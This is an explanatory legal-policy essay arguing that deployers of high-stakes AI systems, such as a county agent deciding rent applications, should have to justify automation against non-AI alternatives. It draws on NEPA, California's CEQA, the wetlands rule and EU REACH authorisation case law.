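# Requiring AI deployers to justify automation against non-AI alternatives

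## What a duty to consider alternatives is

An alternatives duty is a legal duty to compare a proposed action with other ways of meeting the same need before going ahead. It comes from environmental law, and in the United States it has applied since 1970 to federal decisions on projects such as dams, highways and pipelines. Most other countries have comparable rules. The duty is part of a procedure called environmental impact assessment, and since the mid-2010s several legal scholars have proposed that governments copy that procedure for surveillance systems and algorithms.

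Suppose a county benefits office has 6,000 unprocessed applications for help with rent. Its director wants to buy an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. The agent would check each application against income records, approve or refuse it, and send any payment. A county lawyer or auditor would naturally ask how often the agent errs, which applicants its errors affect, and who hears appeals. An alternatives duty would also require the director to explain in writing, before signing the contract, what else could clear the backlog and why the agent is better. The office might instead hire temporary clerks, shorten the form, or use fixed-rule software that approves simple cases and passes the rest to a person. These are non-AI alternatives, ways to meet the need without AI.

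The office in this example is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, and the company that built the agent is the developer. The duty has to fall mainly on the deployer, because the developer sells the same product to many buyers and does not know how long this county's form is or what a clerk costs there. The example is also a high-stakes use, because the agent can stop a rent payment. A use is high-stakes if a mistake can deprive people of their liberty, income or home, harm their health or safety, or do damage that nobody can easily reverse, so drafting the office newsletter would not qualify.

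### The National Environmental Policy Act

The main model is the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on January 1, 1970. It was the first federal statute to use impact statements, according to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. Courts had already interpreted the Federal Power Act as requiring the Federal Power Commission to look into less damaging alternatives before it licensed a dam. NEPA extended this duty to every federal agency.

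The act covers private companies only indirectly, when a project needs a federal permit, money or land. Many states have passed "little NEPAs" that reach further into private projects (Froomkin, *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, 2015). In 2023, Congress narrowed the set of federal actions the act covers. Under the new definitions, reproduced in *Legal and Ethics of Tech* (a 2026 slide deck from the National Association of Environmental Professionals), a "major Federal action" is one that the agency itself determines to be subject to "substantial Federal control and responsibility". This excludes private projects with no or minimal federal funding, and federal loans where the agency has too little control over how the borrower spends the money.

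An agency then assigns each action to one of three levels of review. The lowest is the categorical exclusion, for types of action that the agency has determined do not normally have significant environmental effects. Repainting an office would be an example. The agency writes no analysis unless there are extraordinary circumstances, such as the extinction of a species, which is Froomkin's example. The second level is the environmental assessment, a short public document for actions whose effects are probably not significant or whose significance is not yet known. It ends either in a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the review, or in a decision to go on to the third level, the environmental impact statement. The act requires this full report where an action has a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the environment. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the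 public and other agencies, and answers them in a final version.

The 2023 amendment set deadlines and page limits for both documents. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, lists them in *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)* as two years and 150 pages for an impact statement (300 pages if the proposal is extraordinarily complex) and one year and 75 pages for an assessment.

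Froomkin estimates that perhaps one in a hundred projects that reach the assessment stage go on to a full statement. Some of the rest are harmless. In others, the proposer promises to reduce the damage, and the agency relies on that promise to find no significant impact. Critics call this an institutionalised way around the act. Defenders reply that proposers are cleaning up their designs early for fear of the full procedure, which is what Congress wanted. Froomkin does not think anyone can settle the argument, because agencies rarely check whether the promised measures worked or were even carried out. An assessment also surveys alternatives, but much less thoroughly, so the rigorous comparison that people associate with NEPA happens in a small minority of cases.

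### What the act requires on alternatives

The statute, in title 42 of the U.S. Code (*The Public Health and Welfare*), required a detailed statement on "alternatives to the proposed action", but for its first 53 years it included almost nothing about how to compare them. The Council on Environmental Quality set those requirements by regulation. It called the alternatives section the "heart of the environmental impact statement" (Selbst, 2017, *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*) and told agencies to "rigorously explore and objectively evaluate all reasonable alternatives". Agencies also had to explain briefly why they had dropped other alternatives, and to include the option of taking no action.

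Since June 2023 the U.S. Code has required an agency's environmental impact statement to cover "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are "technically and economically feasible" and "meet the purpose and need of the ...". For the no-action alternative, the agency must analyse "any negative environmental impacts of not implementing" its plan. A separate new clause requires agencies to study and describe feasible alternatives, and it doesn't mention the impact statement.

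These words matter more now than when Congress passed them, because the council issued an interim rule in February 2025 rescinding its regulations. Agencies have been replacing their own procedures since, and NAEP lists several that have moved most of theirs from binding regulations into handbooks or guidance. The phrase "all reasonable alternatives" appeared in the council's older rules but never in the statute, whose wording, "a reasonable range", lets an agency consider fewer alternatives.

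The no-action alternative is the option of not carrying out the proposal, which the agency describes and assesses like the others. It rarely means that nothing happens. In the county office, the backlog would grow, some tenants would lose their homes while they wait, and tired clerks would go on making the mistakes they make now. The agency needs this baseline to assess the agent fairly, since a 4% error rate is worse than a human rate of 2% but better than one of 9%. The 2023 wording has two defects for anyone who wants to reuse it. It requires the agency to count the harms of no action but doesn't mention the benefits. It also lists no action among the options that must meet the proposal's purpose, which no action usually can't do. A drafter would do better to cover no action in a separate sentence.

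The purpose statement is a short paragraph in which the proposer describes the need to be met. Every environmental document must now contain one, and it determines which alternatives the agency will compare, because an alternative has to meet the stated purpose. If the county director writes "decide all pending applications within six months", clerks and a shorter form both qualify, but if the stated purpose is "introduce AI-assisted processing", only rival AI products do.

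Courts limit the search with a "rule of reason", under which an agency must discuss the options that are reasonable in the circumstances, in reasonable detail, and may leave out remote ones. Selbst quotes the federal appeals court in Washington, which held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Morton* (1972) that the act requires no "crystal ball" inquiry and should not demand what is "not meaningfully possible". But the court did not accept administrative difficulty as an excuse, or let agencies drop an alternative merely because it would take new legislation. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the Supreme Court added that an agency need not consider every "conceivable" alternative. Under these rulings the county could leave out the abolition of rent but would have to study hiring clerks, even if the director would need to ask the county board for authority to hire them.

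Courts use the "hard look" test to decide whether an agency seriously examined effects and options. Judges look in the record for evidence of real inquiry and do not assess whether the agency chose well. Since a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, they have had to apply the test with substantial deference to the agency.

### A duty to look and a duty to choose

NEPA imposes a procedural duty, which requires the agency to examine and disclose the options but lets it choose any of them. A substantive duty forbids the proposal if a less harmful workable option exists. Suppose the county office properly compares its options and finds that four temporary clerks and a shorter form would clear the backlog in the same six months, at about the same cost, with half as many wrongful refusals. The director could still buy the agent under a procedural duty after publishing that finding, but a substantive duty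 would forbid the purchase.

The procedural version can still influence decisions through the threat of delay or embarrassment, though many critics have called it toothless. NEPA contains no fines or criminal penalties, as Froomkin explains, but people who think a statement is inadequate can sue, and if they win, the court orders the agency to redo the work. That usually means a long delay. A proposer who fears delay, or fears having to publish an embarrassing comparison, has a reason to pick the better option at the start. The lack of follow-up makes it hard to measure how often proposers respond this way.

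The European Union has a comparable rule in its directive on environmental impact assessment for projects. There the applicant for permission, rather than the authority, has to describe the reasonable alternatives it studied and give the main reasons for its choice. (The directive calls this applicant the "developer". In AI terms it corresponds to the deployer, which is an easy trap for anyone who copies the text.)

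### Impact statements as a model for algorithms

Scholars who proposed extending the impact statement to computing mostly wanted the information it would produce. Governments and companies were installing systems whose effects nobody had measured, and a compulsory report would at least create a record. A forecast of harms can create that record without comparing alternatives, and the proposals differ considerably in how much of the comparison they kept.

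Froomkin wrote about mass surveillance in public spaces through cameras, microphones and the tracking of mobile phones. He treated it as a kind of pollution because it harms passers-by who have no part in the decision. He would have required public bodies, and ideally private companies too, to publish a "Privacy Impact Notice" before starting a large project. This is mainly a disclosure scheme, and alternatives are a small part of it. They appear in his narrowest version, which would build on the privacy assessments that federal agencies already carry out. The White House budget office had told agencies to identify alternatives in those assessments, but nobody outside the government could enforce the instruction. Froomkin would have let members of the public challenge a project in court if the agency's account of the "feasible alternatives" was inadequate.

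Selbst went much further two years later. He proposed that police departments write an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting any predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will occur or who will be involved in them. He went through the council's six requirements on alternatives and found that five apply directly to predictive policing. The sixth, on options outside the agency's jurisdiction, matters little to a police force. A department would have to explain its design choices and measure how well each version of the system works and how unequally it affects different racial groups.

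Selbst's "reasonable alternatives", however, are mainly other algorithms. The department might predict something different, buy better data, or apply a technique that removes some of the disparity. The number of variants is practically infinite, and Selbst accepts that courts will have to decide how many are enough. Doing without the software is covered by the no-action alternative. Selbst calls this alternative crucial but expects departments to skimp on it, because vendors sell these tools as a way to save money and a budget is more tangible to a police chief than harm to a neighbourhood. For the same reason, he insists that the statement come before any spending, since a department that has committed money will ask how to proceed rather than whether to. His proposal is closer to NEPA than anything else in the literature on algorithms discussed here, but a department could still compare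 six algorithms with the status quo and never consider more detectives or better street lighting. Selbst also acknowledges that the duty is procedural and would not necessarily restrain a department that was determined to discriminate.

The best-known proposal, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), draws openly on NEPA but drops the comparison with alternatives. It was written for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Under its framework, a public agency would publish its definition of an "automated decision system", disclose the systems it has or wants, assess their likely effects on fairness and due process, take public comments, and give outside researchers access. The agency would renew the assessment on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years. It would not have to describe any other way of doing the job. The closest requirement is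 to explain why the system will have a net positive impact on the communities it affects. "Net positive" implies a baseline, but the agency could leave it vague.

Reisman and colleagues' main example is the data company Palantir, which gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police. Because the platform was free, it was less visible to the city council, and the mayor's office let the contract expire in 2018 after journalists reported on it. Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment before deployment would have led to closer review and possibly rejection. That seems right, but the reviewers would have considered only the tool and its risks, not what else the police might have done about the same crimes. Without that comparison, a free tool with tolerable risks is hard to refuse. The framework is stronger in one respect than NEPA, which requires a comparison of alternatives but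 provides no veto. Under the framework, the public could go to an oversight body or a court to have a system stopped if it fails to benefit the people it affects.

In 2021, *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* turned from police departments to private firms. In it, Selbst sorts the proposals into those based on NEPA, those based on the data protection impact assessments in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the scored questionnaire that Canada uses for its own agencies. He gives impact assessment two aims, to make builders think about harm early and to leave a record of their decisions and reasons. Neither aim, as he states it, requires anyone to consider going without the system. He also notes that the NEPA model requires assessors to describe the reasonable options they rejected, while the GDPR does not explicitly require this and asks for an evaluation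 of the planned processing. This difference matters most for an alternatives duty. Selbst acknowledges that the GDPR's required list of protective measures might in practice cover some of the rejected options. A legislator who starts from the GDPR and wants assessors to compare alternatives would be safer requiring it explicitly.

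## Choosing how strong the duty should be

A legislator who requires a comparison must also decide what the deployer has to do with the result. Existing laws impose duties of three strengths. The weakest, as in NEPA, requires a decision-maker to examine the options. A stronger duty also requires the decision-maker to give reasons for rejecting a less harmful option. The strongest forbids the proposal unless the proposer proves that every workable alternative would be at least as harmful.

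The burden of proof, the rule on who loses when evidence is missing or unclear, matters about as much as the wording of the test, because evidence on alternatives is nearly always incomplete. For example, a county office can't know how many mistakes temporary clerks would make before hiring any.

### Examining the options

The leading case on the weakest version is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). A company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service wrote an impact statement that compared four sizes of resort with no resort at all. The state's game department warned that the development could cut the valley's migratory deer herd by more than half. The Forest Service estimated the loss at about 15%, reported both estimates, and approved the second-largest resort.

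Four organisations challenged the decision, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Forest Service. The justices wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". They said the agency could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire herd, as long as it had first followed the act's procedures.

The burden is on the opponents, who have to persuade a court that the statement is inadequate. Gaps in the evidence seldom help them. The appeals court had held that an agency without enough information must write a "worst case analysis" based on the worst consequences it could reasonably project. The Supreme Court disagreed. Under the regulations then in force, the agency could summarise the credible evidence that existed and evaluate the likely harm by generally accepted methods. (Those regulations went with the rest of the council's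 rules in 2025.)

NEPA's wording didn't settle whether the act imposed substantive duties. Several lower courts in the 1970s thought it imposed some, as *NEPA's Trajectory* (Kalen 2020) recounts, but the Supreme Court's view that its duties are only procedural prevailed. A drafter should expect courts to read any statute that only demands a report the same way. If the legislature wants the comparison with non-AI alternatives to limit the deployer's choice, it has to write that prohibition into the statute.

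An AI law of this strength could read:

> Before deploying a high-stakes AI system, a deployer shall publish a comparison of the system's effects with those of the reasonable non-AI alternatives and of taking no action.

The county director could publish an unfavourable comparison and buy the agent anyway. If nobody had measured the clerks' error rate, the director could report that, summarise any existing studies, and go ahead.

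In *The Baseline Bar*, Ahmad suggests strengthening this version with environmental, social and economic thresholds that would trigger a recommendation of no action. For the county, the threshold might be the error rate of its present staff. An agent that made more mistakes would fail, and nobody would have to work out which alternative was best. But a very bad status quo makes the threshold easy to meet. If tired clerks now get 9% of cases wrong, an agent that gets 8% wrong would pass, even though a shorter form might reduce the error rate to 3%.

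### Giving reasons for rejecting a better option

California went further than Congress with its Environmental Quality Act of 1970, which covers state and local agencies, including when they approve private projects. The act declares that agencies should not approve a project as proposed if feasible alternatives or protective measures would substantially lessen its significant environmental effects. An option is feasible if someone can carry it out successfully within a reasonable time, given economic, environmental, social and technological factors.

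The agency can avoid this rule in two ways, both of which require written findings. It can reject the less harmful option by finding that specific economic, legal, social, technological or other considerations make it infeasible. If significant harm remains after that, the agency can still approve the project by finding that specific benefits outweigh the harm, which lawyers call a statement of overriding considerations.

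Substantial evidence in the record must support the findings, which shifts part of the burden to the agency. Opponents still have to show in court that the evidence is lacking, but they can attack a particular claim, such as that a smaller building would lose money. If the agency has no figures behind that claim, the finding fails and the court can set the approval aside. The agency may then gather the figures and approve the same project again.

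For AI, the rule might be:

> A deployer shall adopt any non-AI alternative that would substantially reduce the harm of a high-stakes AI system, unless the deployer publishes specific, evidence-based reasons why that alternative is infeasible and why the system's benefits outweigh its remaining harm.

This would make the director's position much harder. The clerks and the shorter form cost about the same as the agent and take the same six months, so the director couldn't plead cost or speed. The county could still show that it had advertised the clerks' jobs twice and found nobody. It could also try a vaguer argument, that temporary hiring conflicts with a county policy of modernising its services. A California appeals court left room for this argument in *California Native Plant Society v. City of Santa Cruz* (2009), when it accepted that a city may reject an alternative as infeasible if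 it is undesirable from a policy standpoint.

This gap is serious for AI because many deployers have a policy of adopting it. A drafter could close most of the gap by listing the acceptable reasons (cost above a stated margin, a deadline set by law, a documented failure to recruit) and excluding a general preference for automation. Kalen's own proposal for NEPA is milder. He would have the Council on Environmental Quality require agencies to balance environmental harms against a project's benefits, which resembles California's second finding without the first.

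### Proving that no better option exists

US law had a stronger test than either of these before NEPA. Under statutes of 1966 and 1968, the Secretary of Transportation could not approve federal money for a highway through a public park unless there was "no feasible and prudent alternative" and the plan included "all possible planning to minimize harm". A dispute over Overton Park in Memphis defined these words. The 342-acre park had a zoo, a golf course and 170 acres of forest. The Secretary approved a six-lane interstate that would have destroyed 26 acres and cut off the zoo from the rest of the park.

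In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted statutes that barred the Secretary of Transportation from approving a highway through a public park if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The government's lawyers accepted that "feasible" was a question of engineering, but argued that "prudent" let the Secretary weigh the loss of parkland against the cost of other routes, safety and anything else that seemed important. The Court disagreed. It reasoned that a route through parkland is always the cheapest, because the public already owns the land and nobody has to leave a home or business. If those savings counted equally with the park, the road would go through the park nearly every time, and Congress would have had no need to pass the statutes. The Secretary could therefore approve the route only if the alternatives presented "unique problems"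 or their cost or disruption reached "extraordinary magnitudes".

An AI system usually costs less per decision than staff do, so a test that gives this saving the same weight as other factors will favour automation in most offices. For the duty to restrain automation, the drafter has to specify how much more a non-AI alternative can cost and still count as workable, and that amount has to be well above zero.

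The ruling was weaker on proof than on substance. The justices gave the Secretary's decision a "presumption of regularity" and did not require formal findings, because neither statute required them. But they refused to rely on affidavits that officials had written for the lawsuit. They sent the case back for a review of the full record as it stood when the Secretary decided, and they let the trial court question the officials if the record was unclear. The missing explanation therefore led to more inquiry rather than a ban, though Interstate 40 never went through the park. An AI law could avoid missing explanations by requiring dated written findings before deployment.

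The wetlands rule under the Clean Water Act deals with missing evidence better. Anyone who wants to put dredged or fill material into US waters needs a permit, usually from the Army Corps of Engineers. *Restrictions on discharge*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids the permit if a "practicable alternative" would do less damage to the aquatic ecosystem without other significant environmental harm. An alternative is practicable if it is available and the applicant could carry it out, given cost, existing technology and logistics in light of the project's overall purposes. Land the applicant doesn't own can count if they could reasonably obtain it.

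A presumption gives special sites such as wetlands extra protection. If a project doesn't need to be in or near the wetland to fulfil its basic purpose, the Corps must presume that a practicable, less damaging alternative exists elsewhere, "unless clearly demonstrated otherwise". In *Bersani v. EPA* (reproduced by Justia), a federal appeals court gives the example of a shopping mall. A mall can stand on dry land, so the builder has to prove that no suitable dry land is available. Under a companion rule (reproduced by FindLaw), a discharge fails the test if there isn't enough information to judge reasonably whether it complies. Missing information therefore counts against the applicant, who is usually best placed to find it.

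This presumption would transfer well to AI. The test could be whether a task needs AI to fulfil its basic purpose. Clerks already decide rent applications without AI, so the county would have to prove that more clerks, a shorter form and fixed-rule software would all fail. Searching millions of satellite images for new forest fires every hour probably needs AI, so the presumption wouldn't apply.

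Mandelker (2018), in *Practicable Alternatives for Wetlands Development Under the Clean Water Act*, notes that the Corps has substantial discretion in applying the test to particular sites, and that practice can vary significantly. A memorandum from the Environmental Protection Agency, which wrote the test, also describes how officials can take account of the relative severity of a project's harm. Some of this flexibility is sensible, because filling a ditch doesn't warrant an exhaustive search for alternatives. But it also makes the text a poor guide to how strict a given decision will be.

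The EU Habitats Directive adds a further requirement. If an assessment finds that a project would damage a protected nature site, Article 6(4) lets a government approve it only if there are no alternative solutions and there are "imperative reasons of overriding public interest". The government must also compensate for the damage, for example by creating habitat elsewhere. Fewer reasons are acceptable for sites with the most endangered habitats or species. The side that wants the project carries the burden of proof. In *Commission v Portugal* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Portugal because it had routed a motorway through a protected bird area without demonstrating that it had no alternative.

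An AI law of this strength could be short:

> A deployer may not use a high-stakes AI system unless the deployer proves that no practicable non-AI alternative would meet the same need with less harm.

The county could not buy the agent on the facts given so far. If the clerks' error rate were unknown, it would have to run a trial with a few of them first. But if the county proved that every alternative was worse, the sentence would let it deploy the agent however harmful it was. The laws just described all address this with a second condition. The highway statutes require planning to minimise harm, the wetlands rule forbids "significant degradation" even where no alternative exists, and the Habitats Directive requires an overriding public interest. An AI law needs a similar condition, such as a maximum rate of wrongful refusals.

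### Chemicals authorisation in the European Union

Most of these rules bind a public body or restrict the use of public land and waters. Apart from the necessity tests in data protection law, few laws require a private firm to prove that it has no safer way to run its own business. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, does so on a large scale and is the closest available test of what would happen if AI deployers had to do the same.

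Under REACH, the EU puts a very dangerous substance, such as one that causes cancer, on a list with a "sunset date". After that date nobody may sell or use the substance without an authorisation. A firm that wants one must analyse the alternatives, their risks, and whether it could feasibly switch. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then invites outsiders to submit information on substitutes, two expert committees give opinions, and the European Commission decides after consulting the member states. A firm that shows it adequately controls the risk gets the authorisation. Otherwise, the Commission may grant one only if the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and there are no suitable alternatives.

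As written, the law is about as strong as an alternatives duty can be, but for years the Commission granted applications with weak evidence on substitutes. Early in the scheme, ECHA's management board noted that the agency had not yet objected in any of its opinions to an applicant's conclusion that it should get its authorisation, and that this left the process open to criticism.

The European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026) does not give the share of applications granted. Its first 20 entries, which cover two plasticisers, arsenic trioxide, lead chromates and a flame retardant, include 14 authorisations, five withdrawn applications and one refusal. The refusal came only after a court had annulled an earlier authorisation for the same substances. This sample is small and leaves out chromium, the largest group, where the Commission has also refused some applications, but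 it suggests that applicants who persist have usually succeeded.

The annulled authorisation shows how the Commission used to deal with doubt. The Dutch company DCC Maastricht applied in 2013 to keep selling two lead chromate pigments, a yellow and a red, for road markings, steel bridges, cranes and similar products. During the discussions, two member states and Norway reported that nobody there used the pigments for yellow road markings, and one of the member states had banned that use 20 years earlier. The Commission accepted that alternatives were on the market but thought they performed less well. In 2016 it authorised all six uses, on condition that customers used the pigments only where nothing else performed well enough. It also required customers to send information about alternatives by the following June.

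Sweden sued and won. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Commission v Sweden* (2021), upheld the annulment on grounds that would apply almost word for word to AI:

- The applicant has to prove that no suitable alternative is available, and if it fails, the Commission must refuse. Absolute certainty isn't necessary, but any remaining doubt must be negligible.
- The Commission can't authorise first and collect the evidence later.
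- A condition that limits the substance to cases where it is necessary merely repeats the legal test. It leaves users to decide whether they meet it.
- A rule that a substitute must involve no loss of performance at all would be unlawful, because it would prevent most substitution and defeat the purpose of the regulation.

The point about performance matters most for AI. An agent can decide a rent application in seconds at any hour, which no clerk can do. If the county could insist that an alternative match this, no alternative would qualify. Under the court's approach, the county would have to accept some loss of speed in return for fewer wrongful refusals.

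The European Parliament brought a second case, over chromium trioxide, a cancer-causing chemical used in metal plating, and it made the burden heavier still. The Commission had authorised the chemical in 2020 for very broad categories of use, and in April 2023 the court annulled most of that decision. The European Commission explains in *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025) that applicants must now describe the use precisely enough for a meaningful search for substitutes, so phrases like "various items" or "for demanding sectors" are too vague. They must also justify each function the chemical performs and the level of performance they need. If they claim that customers would reject a substitute, they need solid evidence, including evidence of their efforts to explain the change to those customers.

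When the Commission checked its pending applications against these standards, it found 12 that didn't comply because the analysis of alternatives was incomplete. Most had failed to justify the function or the level of performance. Before the judgment, it had often been enough for applicants to assert that they needed exactly what the chemical does. The environmental law group ClientEarth had argued in an open letter that the Commission kept asking for missing information only after granting an authorisation, despite the lower court's ruling on lead chromates.

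Winning in court didn't take the chemicals off the market. Under the transitional rules, a firm that applied in time may keep using a substance until the Commission decides. Annulling an authorisation puts the firm back in that position, without the limits the authorisation imposed. To avoid this in the lead chromates case, the Court of Justice kept the annulled decision in force, including its annual caps of 2,100 tonnes for the yellow pigment and 900 for the red, until the Commission made a new one. The Commission refused the application in 2022, almost seven years after the sunset date. In the chromium trioxide case, the court kept the old decision in force for only one year, and the Commission missed the deadline. Since 20 April 2024, the companies covered have been free to use chromium trioxide without having to follow the annulled authorisation's conditions or monitoring requirements.

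The rule that applies by default during a dispute can therefore undo the burden of proof. An AI law should state that a pending application doesn't permit a new deployment. For systems already in use, it should keep existing safeguards in force until the regulator decides again.

The other problem was the volume of applications. Simone Doyle (2025), who heads a risk management unit at ECHA, reports in the conference presentation *Authorisation and Restrictions* that companies had applied for 585 uses, 55% of which involved chromium(VI), the family that includes chromium trioxide. Chromium applications had far exceeded predictions. The European Ombudsman criticised the resulting delays in October 2024, and the Commission replied that they came from the increase in applications and not from leniency towards applicants, as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission will be more transparent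 in its decisions*.

The Commission has concluded that authorisation is no longer the right way to regulate chromium(VI). In April 2025, ECHA proposed replacing it with a general ban that exempts six categories of use if companies keep worker exposure and emissions below fixed limits. The proposal also covers barium chromate, which doesn't currently need authorisation, because companies might otherwise switch to it with no gain in safety. The agency planned to send its committees' opinions to the Commission at the end of 2026. If the Commission adopts the plan, a plating firm in one of the six categories will no longer have to prove individually that it has no substitute.

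In early 2026 the European Commission (2026) was still granting authorisations, allowing chromium trioxide until July 2030 for the shiny coating on plastic parts of coffee machines and bathroom fittings. The only reasoning in the official summary is one sentence stating that the benefits outweigh the risk and there are no suitable alternatives. The Commission used the same sentence for car parts. A reader of the official journal can't tell why a coffee machine needs this coating, although the summaries don't prove that the analysis was poor, because the full decisions are separate documents.

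### Does a strong duty stop useful projects?

The obvious objection to a strong duty is that it would block useful change, because a deployer can never prove that no non-AI alternative would suffice. Lawyers could always think of another one, and offices would keep their backlogs and tired clerks. If a new system is better, every month of delay harms the people it would have helped.

The permit records don't support the claim of a freeze. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Army Corps of Engineers* (2025) that the Corps issued over 3,600 permits between fiscal 2015 and July 2024 under expedited agreements with utilities, gas companies and railways alone. Bloomberg Law's *Army Corps Expedites Hundreds of Projects Under Trump Order* (2025) reports that the Corps approved nearly 800 projects affecting wetlands and waterways between January and September 2025 under President Trump's energy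 emergency declaration. The Corps uses general nationwide permits for activities that do minimal harm, and it renewed them in January 2026 (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits*, 2026). REACH, which imposes an even heavier burden of proof, has mostly resulted in authorisations.

None of these figures gives a refusal rate for the wetlands test, and permits don't show which projects nobody proposed because the test would have blocked them. Deterring some of those projects is part of the law's purpose. Doyle reports that nobody had applied to use 27 of the 59 substances then on the REACH list. In some cases companies probably switched to something safer before the sunset date, and in others there may have been little use to begin with. Her figures don't separate the two, so we can't tell from them how much useful activity the duty prevented or how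 much substitution it caused.

The complaint about delay is better founded. Denver's water utility applied in 2003 for the wetlands permit to enlarge its Gross Dam and received it in 2017, according to the Tenth Circuit's *Save the Colorado v. Graham* (2026), although that review also covered NEPA. For software, even two years would be too long, because the regulator would be judging a product the developer had already replaced. The political reaction to delay can also weaken the duty. In March 2026, an executive order directed the Corps and the EPA to revise the wetlands permitting standards to speed up housing, according to NAWM's *Table of policy changes underway*.

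REACH suggests that officials' time is the scarce resource. Fewer than 600 uses overloaded a specialised agency and the Commission, and there could easily be many times that number of high-stakes AI deployments. A regulator that had to approve each one in advance would probably fall behind, then either approve applications with little scrutiny or let the systems run while it caught up, both of which have happened to some extent under REACH.

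A legislature would therefore do better to make the California version its general rule for high-stakes AI, with a closed list of acceptable reasons for rejecting an alternative. Deployers could then proceed without waiting for a regulator, but would have to produce their evidence if someone challenged them. The legislature could reserve the strongest version for a short list of uses in which the harm is hard to reverse and people or simple software already do the job, which makes it fair to presume that an alternative exists. For those uses, the regulator could make one decision for a whole class of deployments, as ECHA now proposes for chromium. The county's agent could reasonably go on the short list, since a tenant who loses a home over a wrongful refusal may not get it back on appeal.

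## Deciding which AI deployments the duty covers

A duty limited to high-stakes uses needs a way to identify them before anyone has done the analysis. The county office can't write a full comparison for every spell checker and transcription tool, and would probably write them all badly if it had to. Environmental law has the same difficulty because it covers projects ranging from repainting offices to building motorways. It sorts them using the three levels of review: exclusion, assessment and full impact statement.

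Roughly 1% of NEPA reviews are full environmental impact statements, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). The Council on Environmental Quality's *EIS Timelines Report* (2025) counts 1,903 statements that federal agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, or about 127 a year.

The most detailed recent figures cover energy only. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analysed about 32,000 energy reviews, most from after 2000, and found that agencies used a categorical exclusion for 91%. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management, the two agencies with the most complete records. Data from the Army Corps and the Forest Service are incomplete, so there is no exact breakdown for the whole government. Even so, Froomkin's estimate of one full statement for every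 hundred projects that reach the assessment stage now looks too low. If exclusions are about nine-tenths of all reviews and full statements are 1%, roughly one in ten of the rest gets a full statement.

Zapatka and Landau point out that a high exclusion rate doesn't prove the filter works, because a few large projects can do much of the damage. But they found that bigger solar projects were more likely to get a closer review, which is how the filter should work.

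Opponents can also sue over whether effects are "significant", so agencies have a reason to write enormous assessments to protect themselves. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) reports that the assessment for New York City's congestion charge ran to nearly 4,000 pages, and New Jersey still sued for a full environmental impact statement. An AI law would work better with triggers that an official can check in minutes, such as whether the system can send money.

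### Three ways round the filter

A proposer can split a large project into pieces that each look too small to matter. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), a federal appeals court stopped the Forest Service from reviewing a logging road in Idaho separately from the timber sales it would serve. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations also barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking an action into small parts, but those regulations are no longer in force. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency approving an 88-mile railway in Utah didn't have to study the oil drilling the line would encourage. Nobody had split that project to avoid review, but the ruling makes it easier for agencies to review related projects one at a time.

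The county could easily split an AI deployment by buying one tool that reads documents, another that recommends a decision and a third that issues payments. Each would look like clerical help, but together they would decide rent applications. A drafter can prevent this by treating all systems that contribute to one decision as a single deployment, regardless of who supplied them or when the county bought them.

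Claiming an exclusion is simpler still. Federal agencies have more than 2,000 categorical exclusions to choose from, and the Council on Environmental Quality's *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026) tells them to check for one before starting any other review. The guidance isn't binding, but it reads the law generously:

- An exclusion may cover actions that "normally" have no significant effect, which the council interprets as "considerably more often than not".
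- An agency can adopt another agency's exclusion without asking for public comment. It can keep using the exclusion after the first agency has dropped it, if the reasons for it still hold.
- Extraordinary circumstances don't by themselves rule out an exclusion. The agency can still use it after finding that significant harm is unlikely, or after changing the project.

A law requiring deployers to justify automation might exclude "decision-support software" because most of it is harmless, but the exclusion would also cover a tool that recommends evictions. A safer exclusion would apply only to systems that can't take certain listed actions, such as sending payments, changing official records or ranking people.

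The remaining way to avoid a full statement is to promise mitigation, meaning measures to reduce the harm, that no one checks. The Council on Environmental Quality now also lets agencies support a new exclusion by citing decisions that relied on such promises. The agency should write the promised measure into the exclusion as a limit, but it doesn't have to check whether the measure worked. An untested promise about one project can therefore exempt many later projects.

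AI deployers usually promise that a person will approve every decision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, IMDA, warns that people over-trust a system that has usually been right. It suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take, because a low override rate or very quick approvals may mean that they are approving decisions without checking them. An exemption based on human review should depend on those figures, and it should end if one clerk confirms 200 refusals in an hour.

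### Programme-wide reviews and reopening

An agency can write one review for a whole programme and then a shorter "tiered" review for each project. Zapatka and Landau found that agencies seldom do this. Of the 1,326 assessments and statements for low-carbon energy, 161 were programme-wide or tiered. The tiered statements were faster than ordinary ones, but that comparison leaves out the time spent on the programme-wide review.

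This would suit AI well because hundreds of offices face nearly the same choice. A state could compare agents, extra clerks, shorter forms and fixed-rule software for all its benefits offices, and each county would add its own backlog, wages and error rates. But if the state's review concludes that offices should automate, the counties may compare agents only with each other. The state should therefore record the conditions under which the agent was the best option, such as a shortage of clerks. A county where those conditions don't hold should have to compare the non-AI alternatives again.

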